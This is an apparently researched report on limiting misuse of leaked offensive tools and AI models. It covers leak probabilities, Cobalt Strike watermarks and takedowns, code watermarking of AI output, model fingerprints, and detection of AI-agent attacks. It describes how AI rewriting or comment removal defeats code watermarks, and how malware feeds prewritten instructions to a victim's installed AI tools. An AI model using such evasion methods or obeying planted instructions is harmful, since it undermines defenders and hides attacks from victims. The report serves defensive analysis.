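Better vetting helps a great deal in a small programme, but adding customers can cancel the gain. To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 10%, a vendor with 200 customers would need each customer's chance of leaking access to be no more than about 1 in 1,900. With 100,000 customers, it would need to be no more than about 1 in 950,000. Anthropic expects demand on at least that scale, and no two-day check could establish that a stranger poses so small a risk. A developer that wants to serve so many customers has to assume that some access will leak, and limit what each leak can do.

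The estimated chance of a leak also depends on whether we count companies or people. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across about 40 companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each of 40 companies has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. If each of 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 86%. Counting people is probably more realistic for disloyal employees, while counting companies suits false buyers, since the vendor lets in a whole company with one decision.

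Some customers are also riskier than others. If 50 customers each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. If 49 were perfectly safe and one had a 50% chance of leaking, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of a leak would be 50%. Removing that one customer would reduce the risk more than making small improvements to all the others, which is a good argument for vetting even in a large programme.

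Leaks are not independent either. Thirty customers might use the same contractor, so that one dishonest employee there exposes all of them. If the average risk stays the same, such shared weaknesses make a year without any leak more likely than the formula gives, but they also make it more likely that many customers leak at once. A gang that fails to deceive the vendor can also look for the customer with the weakest security, and has more reason to try as the tool becomes more valuable.

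The formula also leaves out the size of the harm. One leaked download can supply every criminal who wants it, as happened when Brute Ratel was shared on forums, so the chance of a first leak matters most. A stolen account for a hosted model serves fewer people, and the developer can close it, so the number of leaks and how long each lasts may matter more than whether one ever happens. If each of 200 customers had a 1% chance of a leak per year, there would be two leaks a year on average.

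### What the record leaves out

Nobody can calculate *p* from these cases, because that requires the number of customers and the number of leaks, and the public record is poor on both. It also omits most of vetting's successes, because when a vendor refuses a criminal who then gives up, there is no attack to investigate or report. A vendor could get better evidence by hiring people to apply under false identities.

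The record also omits undetected leaks, which makes vetting look better than it is. The Shellter Project learned which customer was responsible only after Elastic supplied samples. Bloomberg heard about the Mythos group from someone who knew of it. Researchers noticed Araneida because an aggressive scan of one website led them to an address they already associated with a criminal gang. Criminals who used these tools sparingly, or a spy agency with a single careful team, might never have appeared in the record. Hu's collection also leaves out Cobalt Strike servers that their operators had hidden well.

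A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of careful vetting than it sounds. If the Shellter Project had 50 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking, it would have had about a one in three chance of going its first 26 months without a leak. MDSec's statement that it had seen no abuse of Nighthawk could likewise reflect careful vetting, good luck, or abuse that nobody noticed.

The known cases differ too much for a confident comparison of vetted and unvetted tools. Attackers took about a year to adopt Sliver and only weeks to adopt Artex, both of which anyone could download, while Brute Ratel, which has licence checks, went 19 months before the ALPHV attack. This pattern would make sense if vetting delayed criminals somewhat, but Artex also appeared when criminals were already eager for AI tools, and Shellter Elite 11.0 reached them almost as quickly despite its vendor's checks.

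## Can a leaked copy be traced to its source?

The Shellter Project had to identify the customer whose copy had leaked before it could cut that customer off. Watermarks are meant to make this possible. Each copy puts its mark on the files it produces, so if an investigator finds one of those files on a victim's machine, the vendor can look up which customer received the copy with that mark. That customer is not necessarily the attacker, since the copy may have been stolen.

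### Cobalt Strike's two marks

A licensed copy of Cobalt Strike will not start without an authorisation file, which holds encrypted details of the licence. The customer runs an update program to get this file from the vendor's server. According to Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files*, the server generates a new file each time and gives it a unique ID. Once the file is on a control server, the software copies the ID into the Beacons that the control server produces. The vendor calls this number the Customer ID, and researchers usually call it the watermark. It is four bytes long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. The trial version has the value 0, so the number can't show which prospective buyer leaked a trial.

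A customer with several control servers can have a different number on each, which stops outsiders from linking the servers. Two Beacons with the same number should come from the same authorisation file, but an investigator needs the vendor's records to find the customer's name.

Apart from updates, Cobalt Strike does not contact its vendor, so the vendor learns of a leak only when someone finds a Beacon and reads its ID. Strategic Cyber LLC's *Cobalt Strike Team Server Population Study* describes a search that the company, which then sold the product, carried out in February 2019 to improve its controls on the software. Over 12 days, it connected to live control servers, downloaded Beacons, and recorded each one's ID and version and whether someone had altered the software. Such a search can expose honest customers. The company shared the results with a few parties it trusted, and one of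 them posted many of the servers' domains on Twitter, including some that customers were using for legitimate red-team work.

The second mark is in the release notes, a text file that the licence server sends when a customer activates or updates Cobalt Strike. Hu, who works for the Dutch security company Fox-IT, found that two copies of this file differed only in the blank spaces at the ends of lines. The software calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one space changes, and puts the hash in each Beacon. Hu concluded that the spacing was most likely a watermark unique to each installation, and that the vendor probably kept a record of every version it sent out.

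Someone who replaced the Customer ID but overlooked the release notes would have left a trail back to the original customer. At least some people who made cracked copies did not overlook them. Hu found pirated Beacons in which the hash was all zeros or missing.

### Fox-IT's 128,340 records

Hu's team gathered its 128,340 records between July 2018 and February 2022. The researchers identified control servers by how the servers responded on the internet, then asked each one for a Beacon, much as a newly infected machine would. They published the settings they found in each Beacon, including its watermark, along with the date and the server's address.

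Each installation should have its own watermark, so when many unrelated servers share one, the usual explanation is a cracked copy. Whoever cracks the software usually replaces the customer's watermark with a fixed number, which then appears in every Beacon made with that copy. Hu ranked the 50 most common watermarks and advised defenders that a Beacon carrying any of them was most likely malicious.

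Didier Stevens, a security researcher, had reached the same rule with a smaller collection. *1768.py Version 0.0.7* (Stevens, 2021) lists the numbers that appeared on more than one server in a month of data from two public feeds. It leaves out numbers seen only once because they could belong to red teams. One number appeared at 18 addresses with 15 different encryption keys. Stevens took this as a clear sign of criminal use, since a red team might run 18 servers but is less likely to have set up so many of them separately.

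Neither researcher had an independent list of criminal servers, so they could not measure how often the rule was wrong. Fox-IT also lost five months of data from 2019, and it collected mainly 32-bit Beacons from servers that sent one on request. It took none from VirusTotal and left out Beacons too heavily modified for its software to read. Its sample also lacks well-hidden servers. The ranking is therefore best at identifying criminals who used a common crack carelessly, and is much weaker evidence about a skilled group with its own copy.

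### One number, several gangs

A fixed watermark identifies the crack, which thousands of people may have downloaded, so it can reveal little about who is using it. NCC Group's *Popping Blisters for research*, for example, unpacked 137 samples of Blister, a program that criminals use to install other malware, and recovered 61 Beacons. These carried only three watermarks, which appeared on 38, 21 and 2 Beacons.

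The watermark on 21 Beacons was the ninth most common in Fox-IT's data, and other investigators had reported it in attacks involving the Gootloader malware and the Cl0p ransomware gang. The watermark on two Beacons had appeared in reports on the Royal, Quantum and Play ransomware operations. The most common of the three watermarks did not seem to appear in any public report. NCC Group warns that people can change watermarks, so grouping attacks by watermark is unreliable.

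Silent Push, a company that sells information about criminal servers, is much more confident. Its *No Place to Hide* uses two watermarks to follow one ransomware affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a gang's software for a share of the money. It connects this affiliate to LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and, in 2026, a gang named The Gentlemen. Silent Push flagged one of the affiliate's servers in February, about two and a half months before another security company, Check Point, reported that the same server was used in an attack by The Gentlemen.

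That early warning is evidence that the method finds criminal servers, but it is weaker evidence that one person was behind all four sets of attacks, since several people could share a copy. Silent Push also combines the watermarks with its own undisclosed way of detecting servers, so it is hard to judge how much the watermarks contribute. NCC Group and Silent Push may both be right about their own cases, because a watermark that only a few people use is a better guide to the user than one from a popular crack.

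But even a rare watermark may not identify who runs a server. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, from the security company Hunt, describes a small cluster of servers with the same unusual watermark. They also shared an encryption key, which suggests a single operator, and some used domains that imitated well-known brands. Both a criminal preparing a phishing campaign and a red team simulating one would use such domains. Hunt treated the cluster as suspicious but could not establish who ran it.

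### How far a number should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a known watermark should change a defender's opinion. Suppose a defender finds a Cobalt Strike server and thinks it is equally likely to belong to a criminal or a red team, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 20% of criminal servers use a particular crack's number, compared with 0.2% of red-team servers. These figures, like the others in this example, are only illustrative. The rule is:

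odds after seeing the number = odds before × (share of criminal servers with it ÷ share of red-team servers with it)

The number is 100 times as common among criminals, so odds of 1 to 1 become 100 to 1, or a 99% chance that the server is criminal. If the defender had started with a 10% chance, it would rise to about 92%.

Forgery changes the two shares because criminals may replace the crack's number with another, or red teams may copy the crack's number to make an exercise realistic.

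| Situation | Criminal servers with the number | Red-team servers with the number | Chance that a server with the number is criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody forges it | 20% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Most criminals replace it | 4% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Some red teams copy it | 20% | 5% | 80% |

When criminals replace the number, it remains strong evidence wherever it appears, but it identifies only one criminal server in 25 instead of one in five. The number's absence doesn't clear a server either, because even if nobody forges it, its absence lowers the chance that the server is criminal from 50% to only about 44%.

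Forgery matters more when the vendor wants to identify the customer who leaked a copy. The Beacons a red team leaves on a client's machines contain the team's number, so anyone who obtains a Beacon can read the number and could copy it into a criminal tool. If a customer's number appears in a ransomware attack, the vendor has good reason to investigate that customer, but the number alone doesn't prove that the customer leaked anything.

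### Shellter's expiry time and Nighthawk's builds

The Shellter samples can be linked by their licence expiry time, which the vendor may not have intended as a watermark. Each file made with Shellter Elite includes this time, along with the times at which the file may start running and should disarm itself. Elastic Security Labs listed five criminal samples whose start and disarm times all differed, but all five had the same licence expiry time, 17 April 2026 at 19:17:24.055.

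Two separate licences would be very unlikely to expire in the same millisecond unless the vendor had issued them as a batch. Elastic therefore suggested that criminals had acquired a single copy. This inference assumes that the vendor generated a new time for each licence. The samples carried at least three different infostealers, so several groups were probably using that copy. If the licence lasted exactly a year, it began the day after version 11.0 came out, which would fit the vendor's statement that the customer had bought licences recently.

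Elastic then wrote a detection rule that searches for this exact expiry time. Other customers' licences should expire at different times, so the rule is unlikely to flag their files, but it would also miss a second leaked copy with a different licence. The expiry time becomes visible only after the file's first layer has unpacked itself, so a scan of the original file would not find it.

Elastic could link the samples to each other, but only the vendor could match them to a sale, and only once it had them. This is the clearest public example of a leaked copy being traced to one customer, and it required both companies, which were quarrelling at the time.

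MDSec, the vendor of Nighthawk, planned from the start to trace leaked copies. It puts several watermarks in each customer's build, both in the files the build generates and in other parts of the software. MDSec keeps the details secret so that someone who removes one watermark may miss the others. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from compiling lists of Nighthawk's identifying numbers, as Stevens did for Cobalt Strike. MDSec has instead offered to help security vendors confirm whether activity they find is legitimate. When it described the watermarks, it had not yet had to use them on a real leak.

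### Accounts and stored conversations

The developer of a hosted AI model already has account records showing who made each request, so it doesn't need to hide a mark in the product. If Anthropic or OpenAI can connect an attack to a vetted user's conversation, it can name the customer, and sometimes the individual employee.

Connecting the attack to a conversation is harder. Investigators usually start with what the attacker left on the victim's network, such as a script, a list of commands and the times they ran. The developer would have to search its users' conversations for the same code or the victim's name, which it can do only if it has kept them. Anthropic exempts some customers from the retention it otherwise requires. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves the developer no conversation to search.

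An account also identifies the owner of the login, who may not be the person using it. In the Mythos Preview case, the login belonged to a contractor's employee who was part of the group, so a log would have led to the source of the leak, though not to everyone who used it. If a thief takes over an honest tester's account, the log leads first to the tester.

### Watermarks in AI-written code

Code found on a victim's machine might carry a mark, which would help when nobody knows which developer to ask. One method adds the mark as the model writes. Where several next words would work, a secret key determines which are preferred, and the model chooses those slightly more often. A detector with the key then checks whether the code contains more preferred words than expected by chance. Code offers fewer such choices than ordinary prose, because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

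The other method alters finished code without changing what it does. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) tests a version that might rename the variable "num_val" to "NumVal" and turn "a < b" into "b > a". Each variable name can follow one of four styles, which stores two bits of information, and each of eight kinds of interchangeable expression stores one. A secret key determines which bit of the message each choice represents. Where the file is long enough, several choices store the same bit and the decoder combines them by voting. An error-correcting code then repairs some of the remaining errors.

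Choi and colleagues tested this on 1,750 Python files, some from a public collection and some written by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They recovered the message from every unedited file and found no false matches. They then tried 17 kinds of alteration. The mark survived most ordinary editing, while the strongest earlier method of the same type failed completely after any single kind of change.

Marks added during writing can be fragile too. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that removing comments, the notes programmers write for human readers, greatly weakened two leading methods. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) explains that renaming variables disrupts many marks that carry a longer message because the detector uses the preceding words to work out which part of the message it is reading. The *SynMark* method uses the meaning of the code instead.

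Having another AI model rewrite the whole program is a much harder test. *SWaRL* (2026) used two small models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, to rewrite marked code. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five models, including the much stronger GPT-5.5, and trained its watermark against an AI rewriter that kept improving its attacks. Both papers report a detection score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the detector always rates marked code above unmarked code and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

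| Experiment | What happened to the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Eight variables renamed | Whole message recovered in 97.6% of cases |
| Choi and colleagues | A random 10% of the marked places changed | Whole message recovered in 94.1% of cases |
| *SWaRL* | Rewritten by a small Qwen model | Detection score 0.82 on one set of programming problems |
| *SWaRL* | Rewritten by a small DeepSeek model | Detection score 0.88 on the same set |
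| Zhang and colleagues | Rewritten by five models | Detection score 0.74; 75.3% of the message's bits correct |

The detection scores come from different tests, so they don't show which method is better. But a score of 0.74 after rewriting by strong models is too low to support an accusation by itself. The 75.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would get half the bits right. If errors were independent and uncorrected, the chance of reading a four-bit message perfectly would be 0.753^4, or about 32%. For the 24-bit messages that Choi and colleagues use, it would be about 1 in 900.

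Choi and colleagues argue that their kind of watermark cannot survive if another model rewrites the program from scratch, because that model chooses all the names and expressions again. Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the watermark's message after AI rewriting, which is less random than this argument suggests. They found recurring patterns in hundreds of thousands of rewrites by one model, and training an encoder on 100,000 of them also made the watermark more likely to survive rewrites by models not used in training. Newer models may rewrite code differently, so the developer would have to keep retraining the encoder.

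Most of these marks identify a model. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the message is a short label such as "gpt4". A developer could use a customer number instead, and *MATRIX* (2026) considers marks that identify both an organisation and an individual. But identifying customers requires a longer message. A 24-bit message has about 16.8 million possible values, so unmarked code is very unlikely to produce one particular label by accident. If 200,000 customers each had a number, though, a random value would match one of them about once in 84 times, unless a further check rejected it. Adding bits would reduce this risk, but short scripts have too few names and expressions to hold them. The function that Choi and colleagues use as an illustration is too short to hold even 24 bits.

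The experiments also used ordinary programs, many of them short exercises, and attackers' code may behave differently. Compiling source code usually discards variable names, and much of an AI agent's attack may consist of single commands too short to hold a watermark. Anyone running an open-weight model can also skip a watermarking step that is applied after the model generates the code.

Defenders couldn't check these watermarks as freely as they check Cobalt Strike's. Someone who can query a detector repeatedly can use its results to remove the watermark, so Choi and colleagues would let only the model's developer or a trusted service run the detector. A hospital investigating a break-in would have to send the code away and wait, without knowing which developer's model wrote the code.

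### Fingerprints of a model's weights

If somebody steals a model's weights, account logs and a watermarking service won't cover the copy. The developer can still try to identify the model by a fingerprint. If it has the suspect weights, it can compare them with its own, because separately trained models end up with very different weights. If it can only send the suspect model questions, it can use a secret prompt that it has trained its own model to answer in an odd way that other models would be unlikely to match.

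Further training changes the weights and can stop a model from giving the odd answer. Comparing the weights directly should usually be more durable, since modest retraining leaves most weights close to their original values. But it requires a copy of the suspect model, which a criminal running a private service has no reason to provide.

A fingerprint that is the same in every copy identifies only the model. To trace a leak to a customer, the developer would have to give each recipient a slightly different version, as MDSec does with Nighthawk. That could work for a developer that shared weights with 20 partners. Anthropic and OpenAI do not give customers the weights of their strongest models, so a fingerprint could confirm that a criminal service was running a stolen copy but would not show who had taken it. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a fingerprint would show only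 which model the criminals had chosen.

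## Do detection signatures and takedowns blunt a leaked tool?

Detection signatures and takedowns can still help after vetting has failed and nobody has traced the leak. A hospital under attack can recognise and block the implant on its machines, or have someone switch off the control server, without knowing whose copy of the framework leaked. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from Cobalt Strike.

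### Files, memory and server replies

The simplest signature describes a file. Security software compares each new file with a library of patterns, such as a string of bytes that occurs in every copy of one version of Beacon. Defenders often write these patterns as YARA rules, a format that many products can read. One rule can require several patterns at once, which makes it less likely to match a harmless file.

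A disguised file may show none of these patterns until it runs. The implant then has to unpack itself in memory, where a second scan can find it. Loading an implant can also leave traces. MDSec describes a way of loading Beacon that leaves a rare combination of values in the records Windows keeps about a program's code. A scanner can look for that combination even if the attacker has changed the file.

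Defenders can sometimes find a control server before anyone uses it in an attack, by scanning large numbers of internet addresses and recording how each one replies. Cobalt Strike's control server includes a small web server based on free software called NanoHTTPD, which put an extra space in every reply. Fox-IT's *How an anomalous space led to fingerprinting* (2019) reports that the company used this space for a year and a half to find Cobalt Strike servers. The space appeared even when users had customised Beacon's traffic to resemble something else. In scan records from January 2015 to February 2019, Fox-IT found 7,718 addresses that had sent it. A few probably belonged to harmless NanoHTTPD servers, which were less common on the public internet than Cobalt Strike.

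The vendor removed the space in version 3.13, released on 2 January 2019. Fox-IT published its list of addresses the following month so that companies could search their old records for attacks they had missed. The list included servers belonging to honest red teams, because the space identified the software but not its user. Fox-IT decided that the benefit to defenders outweighed the possible disruption to authorised exercises.

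The fix made the space a better sign of a cracked copy. Licensed customers could update their software, but cracked copies received no official updates, so a server that still sent the space after January 2019 was more likely to be running a cracked one. Recorded Future's *Out of the Blue* (2019) makes the same argument about later patches, each of which widens the difference between licensed and pirated copies. Fox-IT has kept looking for small mistakes like this. Hazenbroek's *The Spelling Police* (2023) describes how criminals make typing errors when they imitate the replies of legitimate software, which gives defenders new ways to find their servers.

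Encryption keys exposed some of the cracked copies more directly. Beacon generates a key to encrypt its messages, then sends that key to the control server, encrypted so that only the server's private key can unlock it. Each control server creates its own pair of private and public keys when it first starts, so two unrelated servers should never have the same pair. Stevens reports in *Cobalt Strike*, an article on decrypting the framework's traffic, that many servers shared key pairs. Stevens and colleagues at the security company NVISO searched VirusTotal and found ten cracked packages that already contained a key file, which the legitimate package does not include.

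Those ten packages held six different pairs of keys. Two of the pairs were in use on 25% of the more than 1,500 servers the team had examined. Like a watermark shared by many servers, a known key pair is good evidence of a cracked copy. An investigator who has recorded the traffic can also use the key pair to decrypt it, read the attacker's commands and see which data left the network.

Several weak signs together can identify a server much more reliably than any one of them. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* combined the web server's unusual replies with two of the framework's default settings. Only six servers showed all three signs, and earlier reports had already connected all six to Cobalt Strike. A test this strict produces few false matches but misses most servers. Even a perfect match could not show whether the software was licensed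 or whether the target's owner had agreed to the attack.

### Why Google spared the newest version

A signature that blocked every Beacon would also disrupt red teams that had paid for the software and had permission to use it. Google therefore wanted signatures that matched only the copies criminals were likely to have. *Google provides rules to detect tens of cracked versions of Cobalt Strike* (Paganini, 2022) reports that Google's researchers found 34 cracked versions containing 275 different program files. The versions ranged from 1.44, released in 2012, to 4.7, the newest at the time.

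Each release of Cobalt Strike usually has its own Beacon component, so a signature can identify the exact version. Google found that the cracked copies in real attacks were typically at least one release behind the version on sale. It wrote signatures for the older versions but not the current one, which paying customers were using, to "excise the bad versions while leaving the legitimate ones untouched". IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike* gives the number of signatures as 165. Google published them for free in November 2022, and security companies including Cisco, ESET and Kaspersky could add them to their products.

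The age of a copy is only an indirect sign of who is using it. A red team that doesn't update will set off the signatures, but it can fix that by installing the new version. A gang with a current copy is a more serious failure. Conti paid for a valid licence, which would normally have entitled it to updates until the vendor noticed. According to Recorded Future, a member of a criminal forum posted a cracked copy of version 3.13 in April 2019, when it was the latest version and only three months old. Other members complained that it lacked some features.

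Google's method would have been little use against the first attacks with Shellter Elite 11.0. Criminals were using it 11 days after its release, so a rule that excluded the newest version would have missed their copy. Elastic's rule, based on the expiry time of one leaked licence, worked better in that case. Google's method suits a product that is updated often and leaks slowly, and someone has to write new signatures for each version once it is replaced.

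### The court order and Operation Morpheus

Signatures protect only the organisations that install them, but taking down a control server can protect every infected machine it controls, even if the owners haven't noticed the infection. The implants on those machines can no longer receive its commands.

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information, to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, the three organisations identified the servers and notified internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which helped take them offline. Microsoft had previously used such orders against particular families of malware, but this one covered a commercial tool that many unrelated groups had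 stolen.

The case included copyright claims because a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike is an altered copy of Fortra's code, and the criminals had also abused Microsoft's code in their malware. Copyright let the companies bring a complaint about the software itself, which was useful because they did not know exactly who was running it. Microsoft did connect the ransomware delivered with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

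Microsoft expected the criminals to try to recover and planned to act repeatedly. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* later reported that the number of infected internet addresses had "plummeted" since April 2023, but gave no figures.

Police forces then organised a larger operation, Morpheus, which targeted 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries during the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency, which led it, reports that 593 of them, or 86%, were offline by the end of the week. Police took some servers down themselves, and they and private companies sent providers abuse notifications, which warn that a customer's server may contain malware. During the investigation, companies shared almost 1.2 million technical details, such as addresses and file patterns, that could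 help others recognise the attacks.

The 86% measures success against servers that investigators already knew about, and does not show what share of all criminal servers they had found or how many operators soon rented replacements.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that, over two years of work with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 domains and redirected their traffic, so implants that contacted those domains no longer reached the criminals. Servers also came down faster after detection, staying online for an average of under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Bob Erdman of Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that automated checks and removal notices explained much of this improvement.

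A week or two is still long enough for many attacks to succeed. *M-Trends 2026*, the security company Mandiant's yearly report on the break-ins it investigates, gives a median of nine days between a ransomware intrusion and its discovery in 2025. Fortra also counts that time only from when somebody detects the server. A takedown may therefore come too late to help the first victim, and mainly protect later ones or force the gang to spend time rebuilding.

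Location also limits takedowns. Erdman said the seized domains were generally under American jurisdiction because the companies had acted through American courts. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that about 42% of the Cobalt Strike servers it tracked in 2025 were in China, and that three Chinese cloud providers accounted for 37% of the worldwide total. The National Crime Agency names no Chinese police force among its partners in Morpheus, and a provider in China can ignore an American court order more easily than an American provider can.

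Criminals can also move to less cooperative providers after a takedown. In May 2025 Microsoft and several police forces acted against LummaC2, a program that steals passwords. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that LummaC2's operators largely stopped concealing their servers behind the American company Cloudflare and moved to networks that tolerate crime. LummaC2 still had the most control servers of any password stealer that year. Its active developers could repair the service. Gangs using a cracked framework lack that support, but they can install the same copy on a new server.

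### Testing the 80% figure

Fortra did not explain how it counted unauthorised copies. Any count made from outside depends on how many servers are running and on how many of them an observer can recognise:

servers seen = servers running × share that is visible

A fall in either number reduces the count, as this illustration with invented figures shows.

| What criminals do | Servers running | Share visible | Servers seen |
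|---|---|---|---|
| Most stop using the tool | 1,000, then 200 | 50%, then 50% | 500, then 100 |
| They carry on but hide better | 1,000, then 1,000 | 50%, then 10% | 500, then 100 |
| Some stop and others hide | 1,000, then 400 | 50%, then 25% | 500, then 100 |

The count falls by 80% in every row, but misuse does not fall in the second row. A starting visibility of 50% is realistic. Recorded Future (2022) compared its scans with work by BlackBerry, which had also extracted server addresses from captured Beacons and found roughly 6,000 servers in 2021. Scanning alone had missed nearly 3,000 of them. Recorded Future had no estimate of how many well-hidden servers both methods had missed.

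Something close to the second row may have happened in 2019, four years before the court order. Recorded Future repeated Fox-IT's search for the stray space and found 388 new servers in February but only 90 in April, a fall of 77%. The vendor had removed the space and researchers had publicised it, so newer servers no longer had it. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the search also picked up 248 unrelated devices that were online for a single day in February. If the 388 includes them, the real fall was from 140 to 90. Recorded Future could not tell how much of the fall came from people using Cobalt Strike less.

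Mandiant's investigations are a better test because they start from the victim. An attacker who hides a control server well still has to place a Beacon on the victim's machine, where investigators may find it. Mandiant reports the share of its investigations that involved Beacon each year.

| Year | Investigations with Beacon | Fall from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | – |
| 2021 | 28% | None |
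| 2022 | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 10% | 33% |
| 2024 | 5% | 50% |
| 2025 | 2% | 60% |

The share fell by two-thirds between 2022, the last full year before the court order, and 2024. That is fairly close to Fortra's 80%, and criminals hiding better on the internet cannot easily explain it. They probably used Cobalt Strike much less, at least against the kinds of organisation that hire Mandiant.

But the court order cannot have started the decline, because the share had already almost halved in 2022. Google's signatures came too late that year to explain much of that fall. Security products had been getting better at recognising Beacon for some time, and Cisco had published its own signatures in 2020. The proportional fall was the smallest of the four in the year of the court order. The larger falls in 2024 and 2025 could be because takedowns became more effective as Fortra automated them, or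 because criminals lost interest in an ageing and heavily watched tool.

Mandiant's figures also have weaknesses. Its mix of cases changes, and espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. Investigators may miss a Beacon that the attackers removed. By 2025 attackers were using such varied malware that the most common program appeared in only 3.2% of investigations, so Beacon still ranked fourth at 2%.

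Server counts show a smaller decline. Spamhaus, which tracks criminal servers, reports in *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) that misuse of Cobalt Strike fell by 41% in the first half of 2024, almost all of which came before Operation Morpheus. Its *Botnet Threat Update Jul – Dec 2024* (2025) reports a 12% rise in the six months after the operation, from 3,348 servers to 3,737. Over the whole year, the number fell by about a third.

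The rise does not prove that Morpheus failed. Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over six months, so a gang that loses one server and rents another can appear twice. The number might also have risen further without the operation. But a rise immediately afterwards would be surprising if Morpheus had permanently removed a large part of the criminal supply. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) similarly describes the effect of police action that year as often only temporary.

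The newer counts are inconclusive. In 2025, Recorded Future saw only a "slight decline" in detections of Cobalt Strike. The framework still accounted for more than half of the control servers it linked to offensive security tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that change came from Recorded Future tracking more tools, and it warns that comparisons between years are imperfect. Bridewell counted 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, at least 34% fewer than the year before, but the same report also gives a 2025 total of more than 6,000, which would mean little or no fall. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) shows that Sliver had replaced Cobalt Strike at the top of its ranking.

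| Source | What it measures | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies observed | 2023 to early 2025 | Down 80% |
| Mandiant | Share of investigations with Beacon | 2022 to 2024 | Down 67% |
| Spamhaus | Servers identified in each half-year | Second half of 2023 to second half of 2024 | Down about 34% |
| Recorded Future | Servers detected, lawful and criminal | 2024 to 2025 | Slightly down |
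| Bridewell | Servers tracked | 2024 to 2025 | Down at least 34%, or nearly flat |

Some of these results may be compatible. Fortra counts only unauthorised copies, while Recorded Future's total includes servers run by red teams. If red teams ran half the servers, an 80% fall in criminal servers alone would cut the total by only 40%. The periods also differ, so a steep fall in 2023 could have come before a slight one in 2025.

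Mandiant's data make a large fall in criminal use likely, but nobody outside Fortra can confirm the 80% figure. The evidence that takedowns caused the fall is much weaker. Takedowns clearly removed servers and shortened the time that known ones stayed online, which may have made Cobalt Strike harder to use. How much that reduced crime also depends on what the gangs used instead.

### Recognising an attack run by an AI agent

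Defenders can write signatures for an AI harness as they do for a framework. Researchers have found Artex control consoles exposed on the internet, so at least some of its users are as easy to find as careless users of Cobalt Strike. Hosting companies could take those consoles offline. As with frameworks, though, the number of exposed consoles is little help in estimating how many users have hidden theirs.

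Code written by an agent is harder to recognise than a cracked framework's implant. Thousands of attackers using the same framework place much the same implant on their victims' machines, and one signature can detect every copy. An agent can write a new script for each victim, so a signature taken from one machine may not match the script on another, even though both scripts do the same job.

Mandiant names two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models while they run in order to evade detection. They still have to contact a model, and a defender may be able to spot that connection on a machine that has no reason to make it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes another program, QUIETVAULT, which looks for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and gives them prewritten instructions to search for configuration files. A defender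 could write a signature for those instructions, at least until the attacker rewords them.

An intruder usually has to explore the network, obtain passwords or access rights, reach other machines and send data out, whatever code they use. Defenders can look for those actions instead of particular files. They first record what is normal for each account and machine, then flag large departures from it, such as an accountant's login that usually opens three shared folders but tries to reach 200 servers in ten minutes. Mandiant recommends this approach for AI tools as well, so that security staff notice unusual instructions or data leaving through them.

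Detecting behaviour was already becoming more important before AI agents arrived. In the ransomware cases it investigated in 2025, Mandiant saw legitimate and commercial tools much more often than malware. Attackers copied files with the same programs that administrators use, and a company cannot block programs its staff need.

Evidence on how well behavioural detection works against agents is still limited. The most encouraging is the NCSC's finding that AI-driven attacks are still noisy. An agent that tries every possible route makes many more failed attempts than a careful person would. However, the NCSC could describe only attacks that someone had noticed, so its sample would miss any quiet agents, much as a scan misses well-hidden servers.

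Other sources had few fully automated attacks to study. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, attackers who combined AI with malware mostly used it to support existing methods and did not run fully autonomous attacks. The FBI's December warning about largely automated campaigns suggests that this has since changed. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without a security team watching, so that test provides no detection rate either. Repeating it with a team on duty would show how many steps the agent completed before anyone noticed, and whether it could slow down and avoid attracting attention if told to.

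Suspicious behaviour is harder to act on than a known file because it triggers more false alarms. Suppose a company has 3 million login sessions a month, ten of which belong to an attacking agent, and a detector flags 95% of the agent's sessions and only 0.1% of the others. Each month it will produce about 3,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so only about one alarm in 300 will be real. Few companies have enough staff to check them all.

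Requiring two different signs before raising an alarm can help a great deal. If each sign has the same error rates and the two are independent, both will appear in only about three ordinary sessions a month and in nine of the agent's ten sessions, so three alarms in four will be real. But the signs are often related. An administrator who scans the whole network late at night may trigger both, and so may an AI agent that the company uses to look for flaws. As more defenders use such agents, rapid and exhaustive activity will become weaker evidence of an attack.

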